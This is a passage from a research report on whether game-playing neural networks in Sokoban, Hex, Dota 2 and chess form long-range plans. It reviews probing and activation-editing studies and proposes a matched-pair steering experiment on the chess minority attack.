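- It marks the first squares of a route next to the boxes and the last squares next to the targets.
- Its convolutions copy each mark one square further along, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when something is in the way.
- Walls produce negative values. The same convolutions spread these back along the route and erase it, which gives another route a chance to grow.
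- Where two routes compete for a square, each direction suppresses the others until one is left.

Suppose a box has six empty squares between it and a target in the same row. The network needs a "right" mark on the box's square and on each empty square. If it starts with the marks at both ends, it can fill the gap in three rounds of copying, whereas starting from the box alone would take six. The actual network is even faster because several layers copy marks within each step.

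Taufeeque and colleagues tested the role of the negative values by making them positive where a route was about to fade. This preserved the neighbouring part of the route in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% of cases in those for imminent moves.

Separating imminent moves from distant ones lets the network plan for two boxes that have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover roughly steps 10 to 50. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves it to a short-term channel.

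The network chooses between routes fairly crudely. It normally prefers short routes, but apparently only because their two ends meet sooner. When Taufeeque and colleagues filled in all but two squares of each of two routes, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one.

Bush and colleagues also watched how the network's route changed when they altered a level partway through. In their examples, the network found a way round when a new wall blocked its route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the shortcut in some levels but kept its old route in others. They suspect that it stops searching once it has a finished route. That would be a simple version of the commitment to a plan that Bratman describes.

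More time also improves the plan. In one set of levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. Bush and colleagues made the player wait before moving, which gave the network extra rounds of computation. The network solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. It has to extend the route back from the far end before it can detect the conflict.

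### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues also used the probes to change the plan. For each label, such as "left" or "never", a probe learns a direction in the stored numbers. They assigned a label to a square by adding the label's direction to the square's numbers.

They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. At every step, they wrote "never" on the squares of the short route. They also wrote an arrow on the first square of the long route until the player or box had passed it. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates with those for random directions of similar size.

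| Layer edited | Player's route | Random | Box's route | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied widely. Each type of level comes from only 25 designs, which Bush and colleagues rotated and reflected to make 200. Even so, the gap is large for the player's routes in every layer and for the box's routes in the later ones. The edits supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and the network computed the rest. The edits succeeded less often without the "never" labels, especially for the player's routes, so part of the effect came from blocking the alternative.

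In a second experiment, Bush and colleagues changed the network's current move by editing its plan for a later one. They used 200 corridor levels that the network always failed unless it had time to wait. They wrote a single arrow on the target at the corridor's mouth, as if the network had already planned for the player to walk in there. The edit was highly successful in the second layer, where it led the network to push the box aside instead of blocking the corridor. This resembles the patching experiments on Leela, except that the researchers inserted correct information instead of corrupting it.

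Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network relies on what it has stored. They erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, but kept what the network could compute from the previous view of the board. Doing this to the 59 movement channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the movement channels. The network therefore depends on a plan that it keeps from step to step, rather than simply working it out afresh each time.

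### Plans that fade with distance

Taufeeque and colleagues also ran their network on levels much larger than those it had trained on. On a 40-by-40 level, which the network failed, the marks grew weaker as the route got longer, and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

Making the weights that update and maintain the plan 1.2 times as large fixed this. The network then solved the 40-by-40 level, and could solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 instead of 15 by 15. A factor of 1.4 was too much on the larger level, where the plan went in a loop and could no longer backtrack.

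So the limit came from the strength of the learned weights, which had only needed to cover an 8-by-8 playing area. Something similar could be true of Leela, where traces of future moves are already faint at half-move 7. But Leela's attention can link distant squares in one layer, and Leela has no comparable chain of marks that researchers could strengthen.

The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four more networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from different random starting points. The researchers still can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. This gap matters because deciding what to do first is a large part of strategy.

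### "Long-term" concepts in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of their own pieces. Pieces never move or leave the board. Players learn patterns that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other to join the pieces.

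Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed an AlphaZero-style program for nine such concepts. They concluded that its network represents short-term concepts best in its final layers and long-term concepts best in its middle layers. Whether this is evidence of long-range planning depends on how they defined "short-term" and "long-term".

They call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win. A bridge is short-term when both of its pieces already connect to the player's edges, because joining them then completes the chain. The same bridge is long-term when it stands alone in the middle of the board. The definition doesn't specify a number of turns or depend on whether the program intends to use the bridge.

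The program played on a 9-by-9 board with an eight-layer network. For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, placing the pattern on some and scattering its pieces at random on others. They trained probes on normal boards and on boards whose cells they had rearranged, always in the same way. A rearranged board contains the same information, but the Hex patterns are gone. The difference in accuracy between the two measures how much the network's training on Hex helps the probe. This difference was large for short-term concepts and slightly smaller for long-term ones.

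Lovering and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between layers. Short-term concepts may need more layers because the network has to process the whole board to determine whether the edges are connected. These concepts also bear directly on the next move, which the network chooses at the end. A third possibility is that the probes for short-term concepts partly detect that the player is about to win, since scattering a pattern's pieces would usually break the winning chain.

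Lovering and colleagues tested whether the program could use the concepts by setting up positions where only one reply wins. By the end of training, it could use all the concepts that help a player connect. But they had joined every pattern to the edges to make the right reply clear, so these tests covered only the short-term versions of the concepts. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether the representations affect the program's choice of moves.

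In any case, the program would have been a poor choice for testing whether plans persist, because an observer could easily mistake a delay in winning for a change of plan. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, and from one won position it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

### Later objectives in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The average game lasts about 40 minutes. Defensive towers stand in the way, so a team has to decide which to attack and when. OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, to play the game. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public.

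Each hero has its own network with a memory, known as its hidden state. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict later events from this hidden state. The events included:

- which enemy buildings the team would destroy, and which of its own it would lose
- which part of the map a hero would reach
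- upcoming kills and deaths
- how a hero's wealth would rank within the team

For events such as the fall of a tower, the decoder learned to predict a number that shrinks with the time remaining:

label now = the larger of 0.9989 × (label one time step later) and x

Here x is 1 if the event happens on the next time step and 0 otherwise. A time step lasts about 0.13 seconds, so a tower that will fall in 30 seconds gets a label of about 0.78, and one that will fall in 90 seconds gets about 0.47. A prediction near 0 means the event is far off or unlikely.

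Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the program played against itself. They report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and the decoders made correct predictions earlier with later versions of the program. The memory learned this even though training adjusted it over stretches of only 2.1 seconds. Ninety seconds is nearly 700 time steps but less than 4% of an average game. The same share of a 40-move chess game would be about three half-moves.

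Their best examples come from two games against OG, the world champions. In one, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In the other, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map, then also predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base as the team approached. When an enemy hero came to defend the second tower, the decoders stopped predicting an attack on it.

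That looks like a team giving up an aim because the situation has changed. But the decoders could also predict which of the team's own buildings the enemy would destroy, and those predictions kept improving after the ones about the team's targets had levelled off. So the hidden state clearly contains forecasts of things the team doesn't want. An attack may be predictable because the program has chosen it, or because five heroes are already walking towards a tower.

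Raiman and colleagues don't report how well a decoder does with only the raw game state, so it's unclear how much of the prediction comes from such visible clues. They also didn't alter the hidden state to see whether the team would choose another tower. They propose that the memory keeps the program's actions consistent over long stretches, but they didn't erase it as Taufeeque and colleagues did in Sokoban.

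### How the results do on the tests for a plan

| Test | Sokoban | Hex | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents long-run features | yes | yes | probably, but no raw-input baseline |
| Uses them to choose moves | yes | not tested | not tested |
| Represents a future configuration that different move orders can reach | partly | no | partly |
| Keeps the aim until circumstances change | yes | not tested | in a few examples |
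| Several later moves change when researchers alter the aim | yes | not tested | not tested |

Sokoban gets only "partly" on the third test because its plans are not fully abstract. The arrows leave the order of the boxes open but fix the exact squares each box will cross. A bridge in Hex guarantees a future connection whichever cell the opponent fills, but the probes may have detected only the pieces already on the board. In Dota 2, the prediction that a team will destroy a tower is abstract enough because there are many ways to do it, but it may be only a forecast rather than a plan.

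### Memory, opponents and fixed goals

| Condition | Sokoban | Hex | Dota 2 | Chess (Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory between turns or steps | yes | no | yes | no |
| Opponent | none | one player | five heroes | one player |
| Goals | target squares | two edges | enemy base and towers | checkmate, with strategic aims left to the player |
| What researchers could label | each box's route | patterns of pieces | buildings, places and kills | squares of later moves |

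Leela's lack of memory is probably not the biggest obstacle. Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban network with 24 convolutional blocks and no memory, and found preliminary evidence of the same kind of plan. The planned routes grew from one block to the next within a single step. In two of the four levels they show, the network had a working plan by the tenth block. Edits to the first block could redirect the plan, but they had to be four times as strong. A network with no memory between turns can therefore plan many moves ahead.

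Memory does give a network more time to plan, however. The Sokoban network with memory could keep extending a route while the player waited, but Leela has to finish within its 15 layers. Memory also makes it easier to test whether a plan lasts, because researchers can erase what the network has stored.

The absence of an opponent is a harder problem. In Sokoban, nothing changes unless the player moves, so an arrow stays correct until the player follows it. In the minority attack, an arrow from b4 to b5 might be right if Black develops a piece but wrong if Black first puts a pawn on b5. The network would need different arrows for different replies, or a less specific plan, such as "create a weak pawn on that side". Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence from a small version of Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player, but these follow a fixed search rule, so they are much easier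 to plan around than a chess opponent.

Sokoban also specifies most of the goal in advance. The input shows the target squares, and every solution ends with a box on each of them. The network still chooses which box goes to which target, and it sometimes revises that choice when two routes lead to the same target. White has a wider choice in a Carlsbad position and can aim for a weak pawn, a central advance or an attack on the king, but nothing on the board marks any of these as the goal.

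This also makes chess plans harder to label. In Sokoban, the finished level shows where every box went, which is nearly the whole plan. The record of a chess game may show that Black ended up with a weak pawn on c6, but not whether White was aiming for it ten moves earlier.

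## Why have the findings stayed tactical, and what experiment could go further?

Researchers who use chess puzzles don't have to work out what a player was aiming for, because the solution includes the later move to look for. That made puzzles a good choice for showing that Leela looks ahead, but it also kept the results close to tactics. Five other features of the research had the same effect. The findings below come from the studies named, while the remedies, the trial run of the minority attack and the final experiment are this report's proposals.

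### Puzzles have one winning move

Lichess makes its puzzles from games played on the site. It announced the current system in *New Puzzles are here!*, promising puzzles with "a single, crystal-clear solution". The system went live on 22 December 2020, according to Lichess' *Changelog 2020* (2020). By July 2026, Lichess had gone through 600 million analysed games, re-examined the interesting positions with Stockfish, and published 6,057,356 puzzles.

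Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, explain how the generator checks that there is only one solution. Stockfish first looks for a forced mate within 15 moves. If it finds one, the player must have no other way to force mate. If it finds none, it converts its score for each move into a chance of winning, w, and compares the two best moves:

w(best move) − w(second-best move) ≥ 0.7

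The generator then plays the best move and the opponent's best reply, and repeats the test on the player's next turn. The opponent's moves don't have to pass the test. Lichess also rejects positions where the player isn't winning by enough. Feng and colleagues dropped this rule in their version and lowered the threshold to 0.5.

A commenter in the Lichess discussion *Blind mode tutorial* says that puzzles without a mate always start from a blunder. This is consistent with the counts in Lichess' *Puzzle Themes*, where about 99% of the puzzles lead to mate or to an advantage of at least two pawns. About two thirds take the player only one or two moves, and 8% take four or more.

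Good strategic moves seldom pass such a test because the alternatives are nearly as good. Lichess also publishes Stockfish's evaluations of 394,669,566 positions, some with several lines of play. In one search from its printed sample, three different first moves for White score 1.90, 1.86 and 1.76 pawns, which are too close for the position to become a puzzle.

This second collection would therefore be a better source for a study of plans. Researchers could keep positions where at least three moves score within 0.2 pawns of the best and none of them wins anything by force. *Open sourced positional puzzles* is a smaller starting point, with 2,200 positions from Lichess games sorted by theme and difficulty. Three very strong players helped find positions whose best moves are positional. But each position still has a best move, so the set is better suited to testing single quiet moves than whole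 plans.

### The filter favours calculation

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that a smaller, weaker network could not solve, rather than using Lichess's difficulty ratings, which reflect what people find hard. This filter makes sense for studying look-ahead but is a poor choice for studying plans, because such a network can learn common strategic moves just from their frequency in training. The filter would then remove a position even if the larger network had chosen the same move as part of a plan.

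A better comparison would be between players who differ in strategic skill. Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves, makes this fairly easy because it takes a player's rating as an input. Researchers can change its skill without changing any of its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this input to study where in the network the computation happens. Litman removed the output of each of the 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much a move's score changed. The average depth of the computation is then

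depth = sum of (layer number × total effect of that layer's heads) / sum of all effects

If the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 have a total effect of 1, the depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the depth rises to 4, although layer 2 contributes as much as before. Litman found roughly this pattern. As the rating rose, one early head kept a nearly constant effect, while the effects of later heads grew.

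The study's main example is still tactical, a knight fork that attacks the king and queen at once. The fork's depth increased by 0.88 layers between ratings of 700 and 2500, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. The network's best alternative moves in the same positions also shifted, by 0.22 to 0.29 layers. Its blunders and quiet moves shifted too, but Litman included the quiet moves only as a comparison and did not ask whether they served a plan.

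Greater depth is therefore not a sign of planning, and depth doesn't seem to increase with the length of the calculation. Litman subtracted the shift of the best other move from the shift of the puzzle's solution. The difference was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.12 for mates in three and 0.10 for very long solutions without mate.

Researchers could still use the rating input to select positions where Maia-3 prefers moves that fit the minority attack at a rating of 2300 but not at 1300. They would also have to exclude positions with hidden tactics. Feng and colleagues score puzzles mainly by how deep Stockfish must search before it first finds the solution, with later discoveries scoring higher. A study of plans could instead use the same search statistics to keep only positions where searching deeper never reveals a sudden gain.

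### The effect is measured on one move

Most of the look-ahead experiments measure the log odds of a single correct move. This measure could easily miss a change of plan, because a plan spreads its effect over several acceptable moves. Suppose researchers alter some activations in a Carlsbad position and get the following made-up results.

| Move | Fits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to b4 | minority attack | 30% | 20% |
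| Rook to b1 | minority attack | 25% | 15% |
| Pawn to a3 | minority attack | 10% | 5% |
| Pawn to f3 | central advance | 12% | 27% |
| Pawn to e4 | central advance | 8% | 18% |
| All others | neither | 15% | 15% |

The log odds of b4 fall by only 0.54. That drop would not stand out, because it was about the average for the most influential unrelated square in the experiments by Jenner and colleagues. But the total probability of the moves that fit the minority attack falls from 65% to 40%, while that of the central moves rises from 20% to 45%, so the central plan is now the more likely one. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two groups falls from 1.18 to −0.12, a drop of 1.30.

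The remedy is to measure groups of moves over several turns. Some moves belong to more than one group, such as Botvinnik's rook move to b1, which kept his options open. Researchers should decide how to count these moves before they see the results. The 609 puzzles that Cruz collected are a step in this direction because each has two good first moves, but each of those moves still begins a specific line of play.

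### Plans have no agreed labels

Lichess's software detects some puzzle themes, and users vote on others. A puzzle counts as a fork puzzle if someone looking for fork puzzles would like to see it. This works because anyone can check whether a piece attacks two others, but there is no similar check for whether White intends to create a weak pawn.

Banaee and Lowry's formal model of chess strategies shows how hard it is to define a strategy. They chose three that develop over several moves and that a computer can measure: attacking the king, sacrificing material for positional gains, and dominating space. None of the model's seven qualities describes the pawn structure, so the minority attack has no obvious place in it. Even the king attack is hard to define. Their definition gives the attacker low vulnerability, because the attacker's king should stay safe, but their recognition rule requires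 high vulnerability. A chess player could defend either choice, since some attacks are careful and others reckless.

Their model represents every game twice, once from each player's point of view. Labels for plans should also be specific to each player, because a weak black pawn on c6 is a goal for White but a problem for Black.

The labels could come from two sources. Three strong players would independently choose a plan for each position from a short list that includes "no clear plan". Leela would also play each position out many times, and a program would record how often White traded pawns on c6 or advanced in the centre. Researchers would keep the positions where both sources agreed.

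They should also report how often the players agreed with one another, corrected for chance. With three equally common plans, two people choosing at random would agree a third of the time. If the players agreed on 60% of positions, their corrected score would be only (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### An aim may not be on any one square

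Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves on the squares where pieces start and land because the policy head uses those squares to compute the current move. They were right about the landing squares, but Cruz found that the starting squares had almost no effect.

It is much harder to guess where the network would store the aim of a minority attack. It could be on b5, where the attack takes place, on c6 or d5, where the weak pawn may appear, or on the white rooks' squares. If it is on all of them at once, altering one square might do nothing, because the others would still hold the information. Cruz acknowledges that the method can miss effects spread over several components.

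One remedy is to change a single direction in the activations on all 64 squares and leave everything else alone. Let a be the activations on a square in the original position, b those on the same square in a similar position that calls for another plan, and v a direction of length 1 that separates the two plans. Then

new activations = a − (a · v)v + (b · v)v

With two activations, a = (3, 2), b = (1, 5) and v = (1, 0), the result is (1, 2). The first number comes from the other position, and the second is unchanged. A search over thousands of directions would probably find one that works by chance, so researchers would have to choose v on one set of positions and test it on another. They would also need to compare it with random directions that change the activations by the same amount.

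### An aim can look like a feature of the board

A long-range aim usually has a lot to do with the pawns and with who is winning, and both are much easier to read from a network. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, show how far a program can get on the second. Their program, SOLIS, turns each position into a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. Its training pulls two positions together if Stockfish's estimates of White's winning chances differ by less than 0.05, and pushes other pairs apart. The program then computes one direction through this space:

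advantage direction = (average of positions won for White − average of positions won for Black), scaled to length 1

White prefers moves that lead further along this direction, and Black prefers moves that lead the other way. SOLIS searches five half-moves ahead and keeps three moves at each step, so it examines at most 364 positions per move. With this search, it reaches a rating above 2500.

Hamara and colleagues call this planning, and their pictures of won games show fairly smooth paths towards the winning side. But nothing in the training separates positions by plan. It treats two Carlsbad positions with winning chances of 0.55 and 0.56 as similar even if the right plan is the minority attack in one and a central advance in the other. The program also can't distinguish a mate in one from a mate in 20, since both count as certain wins. In one game it had many winning continuations for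 several consecutive moves but only drew. A smooth path through a network's activations may therefore show only that one player's advantage is growing.

The same training method could be more useful if researchers applied it to Leela's activations with different pairs. The training would pull together positions that share a plan but differ in evaluation, and push apart positions that have equal evaluations but different plans.

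A probe also needs a check on how much it can memorise. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for this, in a paper that Jenner and colleagues cite for the form of their own probe. In the original version, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are meaningless, a probe can only memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

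A control task for chess could assign a random plan to each arrangement of pawns and rooks, using the same arrangements in training and testing. A probe that scored 80% on real plans and 55% on random ones would have a selectivity of 25 points. If it scored 78% on the random ones, the 80% would be very weak evidence that the network encodes plans, because the probe could do nearly as well by memorising labels. The control task tests only for memorisation, so researchers also need separate probes that receive only the board, to measure how much of the answer is already visible there.

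### The minority attack as a puzzle

Applying each step of the published method to Reshevsky's b4 shows how many of these obstacles the move would meet. The verdicts are judgements based on the rules of each step, as nobody has run the software on this position.

| Step | What it requires | Reshevsky's b4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of position | usually a blunder by the opponent | probably fails, since the plan needs no blunder |
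| Single solution | a gap of 0.7 in winning chances | fails, since preparatory moves are about as good |
| Size of the win | a clear advantage | fails, since White gains a small edge at most |
| Length | at least three half-moves, with one good move each time | fails, since White has a choice again next turn |
| Weak network | 10% or less for each of White's moves | doubtful, since b4 is a standard move |
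| T82 | at least 50% for each of White's moves | doubtful, since several moves share the probability |
| Black's reply | at least 50% from the weak network | probably fails, since Black has several sensible replies |
| Altered position | one small change that makes the move bad | might pass |
| Patching | a known square for half-move 3 | fails, since White's next move could go to several squares |

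The attack is excluded before any neural network processes the position, and lowering one threshold would not change that. If b4 gave White a 56% chance of winning and a rook move gave 54%, the gap would be only 0.02, too small to meet even Feng and colleagues' threshold of 0.5.

The end of the plan is much more likely to appear in a puzzle collection, because Byrne may well have had only one good move when he finally took the pawn on c6. The collection could therefore include the tactic that wins the weak pawn but leave out the 37 moves that led up to it.

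The altered-position step is the most promising one for studying plans. Jenner and colleagues moved pieces, so their method could put a black knight on d6, where it guards b5. They never moved pawns, which kept the number of candidates manageable but meant the method could not test Black's defence of putting a pawn on b5. They also rejected changes that lowered the weak network's log odds for the move by more than 0.2. A knight on d6 might pass that test if the weak network plays b4 whether or not b5 is guarded.

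### A proposed experiment: positions in matched pairs

The experiment would start with about 1,500 Carlsbad positions from Lichess's evaluated positions and master games. In each, several moves should be about equally good, no short tactic should decide the game, and every label for White's best plan should be the minority attack.

Each position would then have a second version with identical pawns but one changed detail that makes the attack unsound and another plan better. For instance, Black's knight might stand on d6 instead of f6. Litman's study offers a model for such changes. To separate the parts of a fork, Litman moved the enemy king to the nearest safe square, so that the knight still attacked the queen but no longer gave check. Every altered board had to be legal, and the knight had to remain safe from capture.

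For the minority attack, the change should also leave Leela's estimate of the result almost the same, because otherwise a probe could tell the two positions in each pair apart by which side stands better. A third version of each position would put the same knight on a square where it makes no difference to the plan. If the network responds just as strongly to that change, it is responding to the knight's placement rather than to the plan.

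Labelling the positions would take more effort than running the computations. If three players each spent a minute on each of 3,000 positions, they would need 150 hours in total. Cruz ran all the look-ahead experiments in two days on a single consumer graphics card.

### Probes with stricter baselines

Researchers would train probes on 1,000 of the pairs and test them on the other 500, keeping positions from the same game in the same set. The probe would score both positions in each test pair for the minority attack, and it would be correct if it gave the higher score to the position where the attack is sound. Both positions have the same pawn structure, so a probe that uses only the pawns can't do better than 50%. With 500 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy from guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, so even 60% would be well above chance.

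The score should also clearly beat those of probes that receive:

- only the board
- the board and the move that Leela is about to play
- the activations of a copy of T82 with random weights

The board-only probe could be a small neural network, so that it can combine the positions of several pieces. It should be smaller than T82, because a network as large as T82 might, with enough training, learn to recognise the right plan by itself. Matching its performance would then provide little evidence about what T82 represents.

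To test flexibility, researchers would also train a probe on positions where the weak pawn will appear on c6 and check that it still works when the pawn will appear on d5. To test persistence, they would run the probe on every turn of whole games and check whether its reading lasts as long as the plan makes sense.

### Steering for fifteen turns

The next step is to change the plan inside the network. Researchers would start with a single forward pass on one position and use the formula above to replace the minority-attack component with the one for a central advance. Probability should shift from the moves that fit the minority attack to those that fit the central advance, and the outputs of the probes for half-moves 3, 5 and 7 should change to match.

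They would then let Leela play 15 turns from 200 positions where both plans are sound, without outside search. That takes the game to half-move 29, just past the point where Reshevsky played b5. Since the network has no memory, they would have to apply the change again on every turn. They would compare four conditions:

1. no change
2. a push towards the central advance
3. a push of the same size in a random direction
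4. a direct increase in the score for the pawn move to e4

The last condition shows what a mere preference for the move e4 looks like. If pushing the network towards e4 has changed a plan, White should usually prepare the advance first by putting a knight on e2 and a pawn on f3.

The opponents should vary, because a plan that works against only one kind of reply is hard to tell from a memorised line. They could include Stockfish at reduced strength, Maia-3 at two ratings, and a program that chooses one of Black's standard defences whenever it can. With four opponents and four conditions, 200 starting positions give 3,200 games. Games from the same starting position will resemble one another, so the sample size for the statistics should be 200 positions, not 3,200 games.

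### Which results would count?

| Measurement | For a plan | Against a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | the probe clearly beats all the baselines and has high selectivity | a small network does as well from the board alone |
| Different weak pawns | a probe trained on c6 also works for d5 | it works only for the square it learned |
| Successive turns | the reading lasts through quiet moves and fades when the plan stops working | it changes with every move, or never changes |
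| One reading of the position | later moves change along with the first | only the first move changes |
| Games of 15 turns | preparation comes before e4, and White drops the plan if Black stops it | White plays e4 at once, or carries on regardless |

A good result on the matched pairs would show that the network can forecast which plan suits the position, but the later rows are needed to show that the forecast guides its moves. In the row for successive turns, researchers should compare the network's changes of plan with the players' labels before counting those changes against it.

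The most troublesome of several possible sources of a false positive is that the position on the board may be enough to prompt the later moves. Once the intervention has led White to play f3 and put a knight on e2, e4 may be the natural move for any strong player. Researchers could check this by stopping the intervention after three turns. If White still makes the central advance as often as when the intervention continues, the later moves are no evidence that the network still represents the aim.

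The push could also damage the network's play in ways that happen to look strategic. Testing the steered network on ordinary puzzles would reveal general damage. The push should have little effect in positions with a different pawn structure, where a central advance makes no sense. If White still advances pawns there, the direction probably represents pawn moves rather than a plan.

A negative result would be hard to interpret unless the method had first found a plan in a network known to have one. The Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues would be a good trial, with the assignment of boxes to targets replacing the chess plan. SOLIS could be used to check for false positives. It was trained on evaluations but not on moves, so if the method found a lasting minority attack there too, the tests would be too easy to pass.
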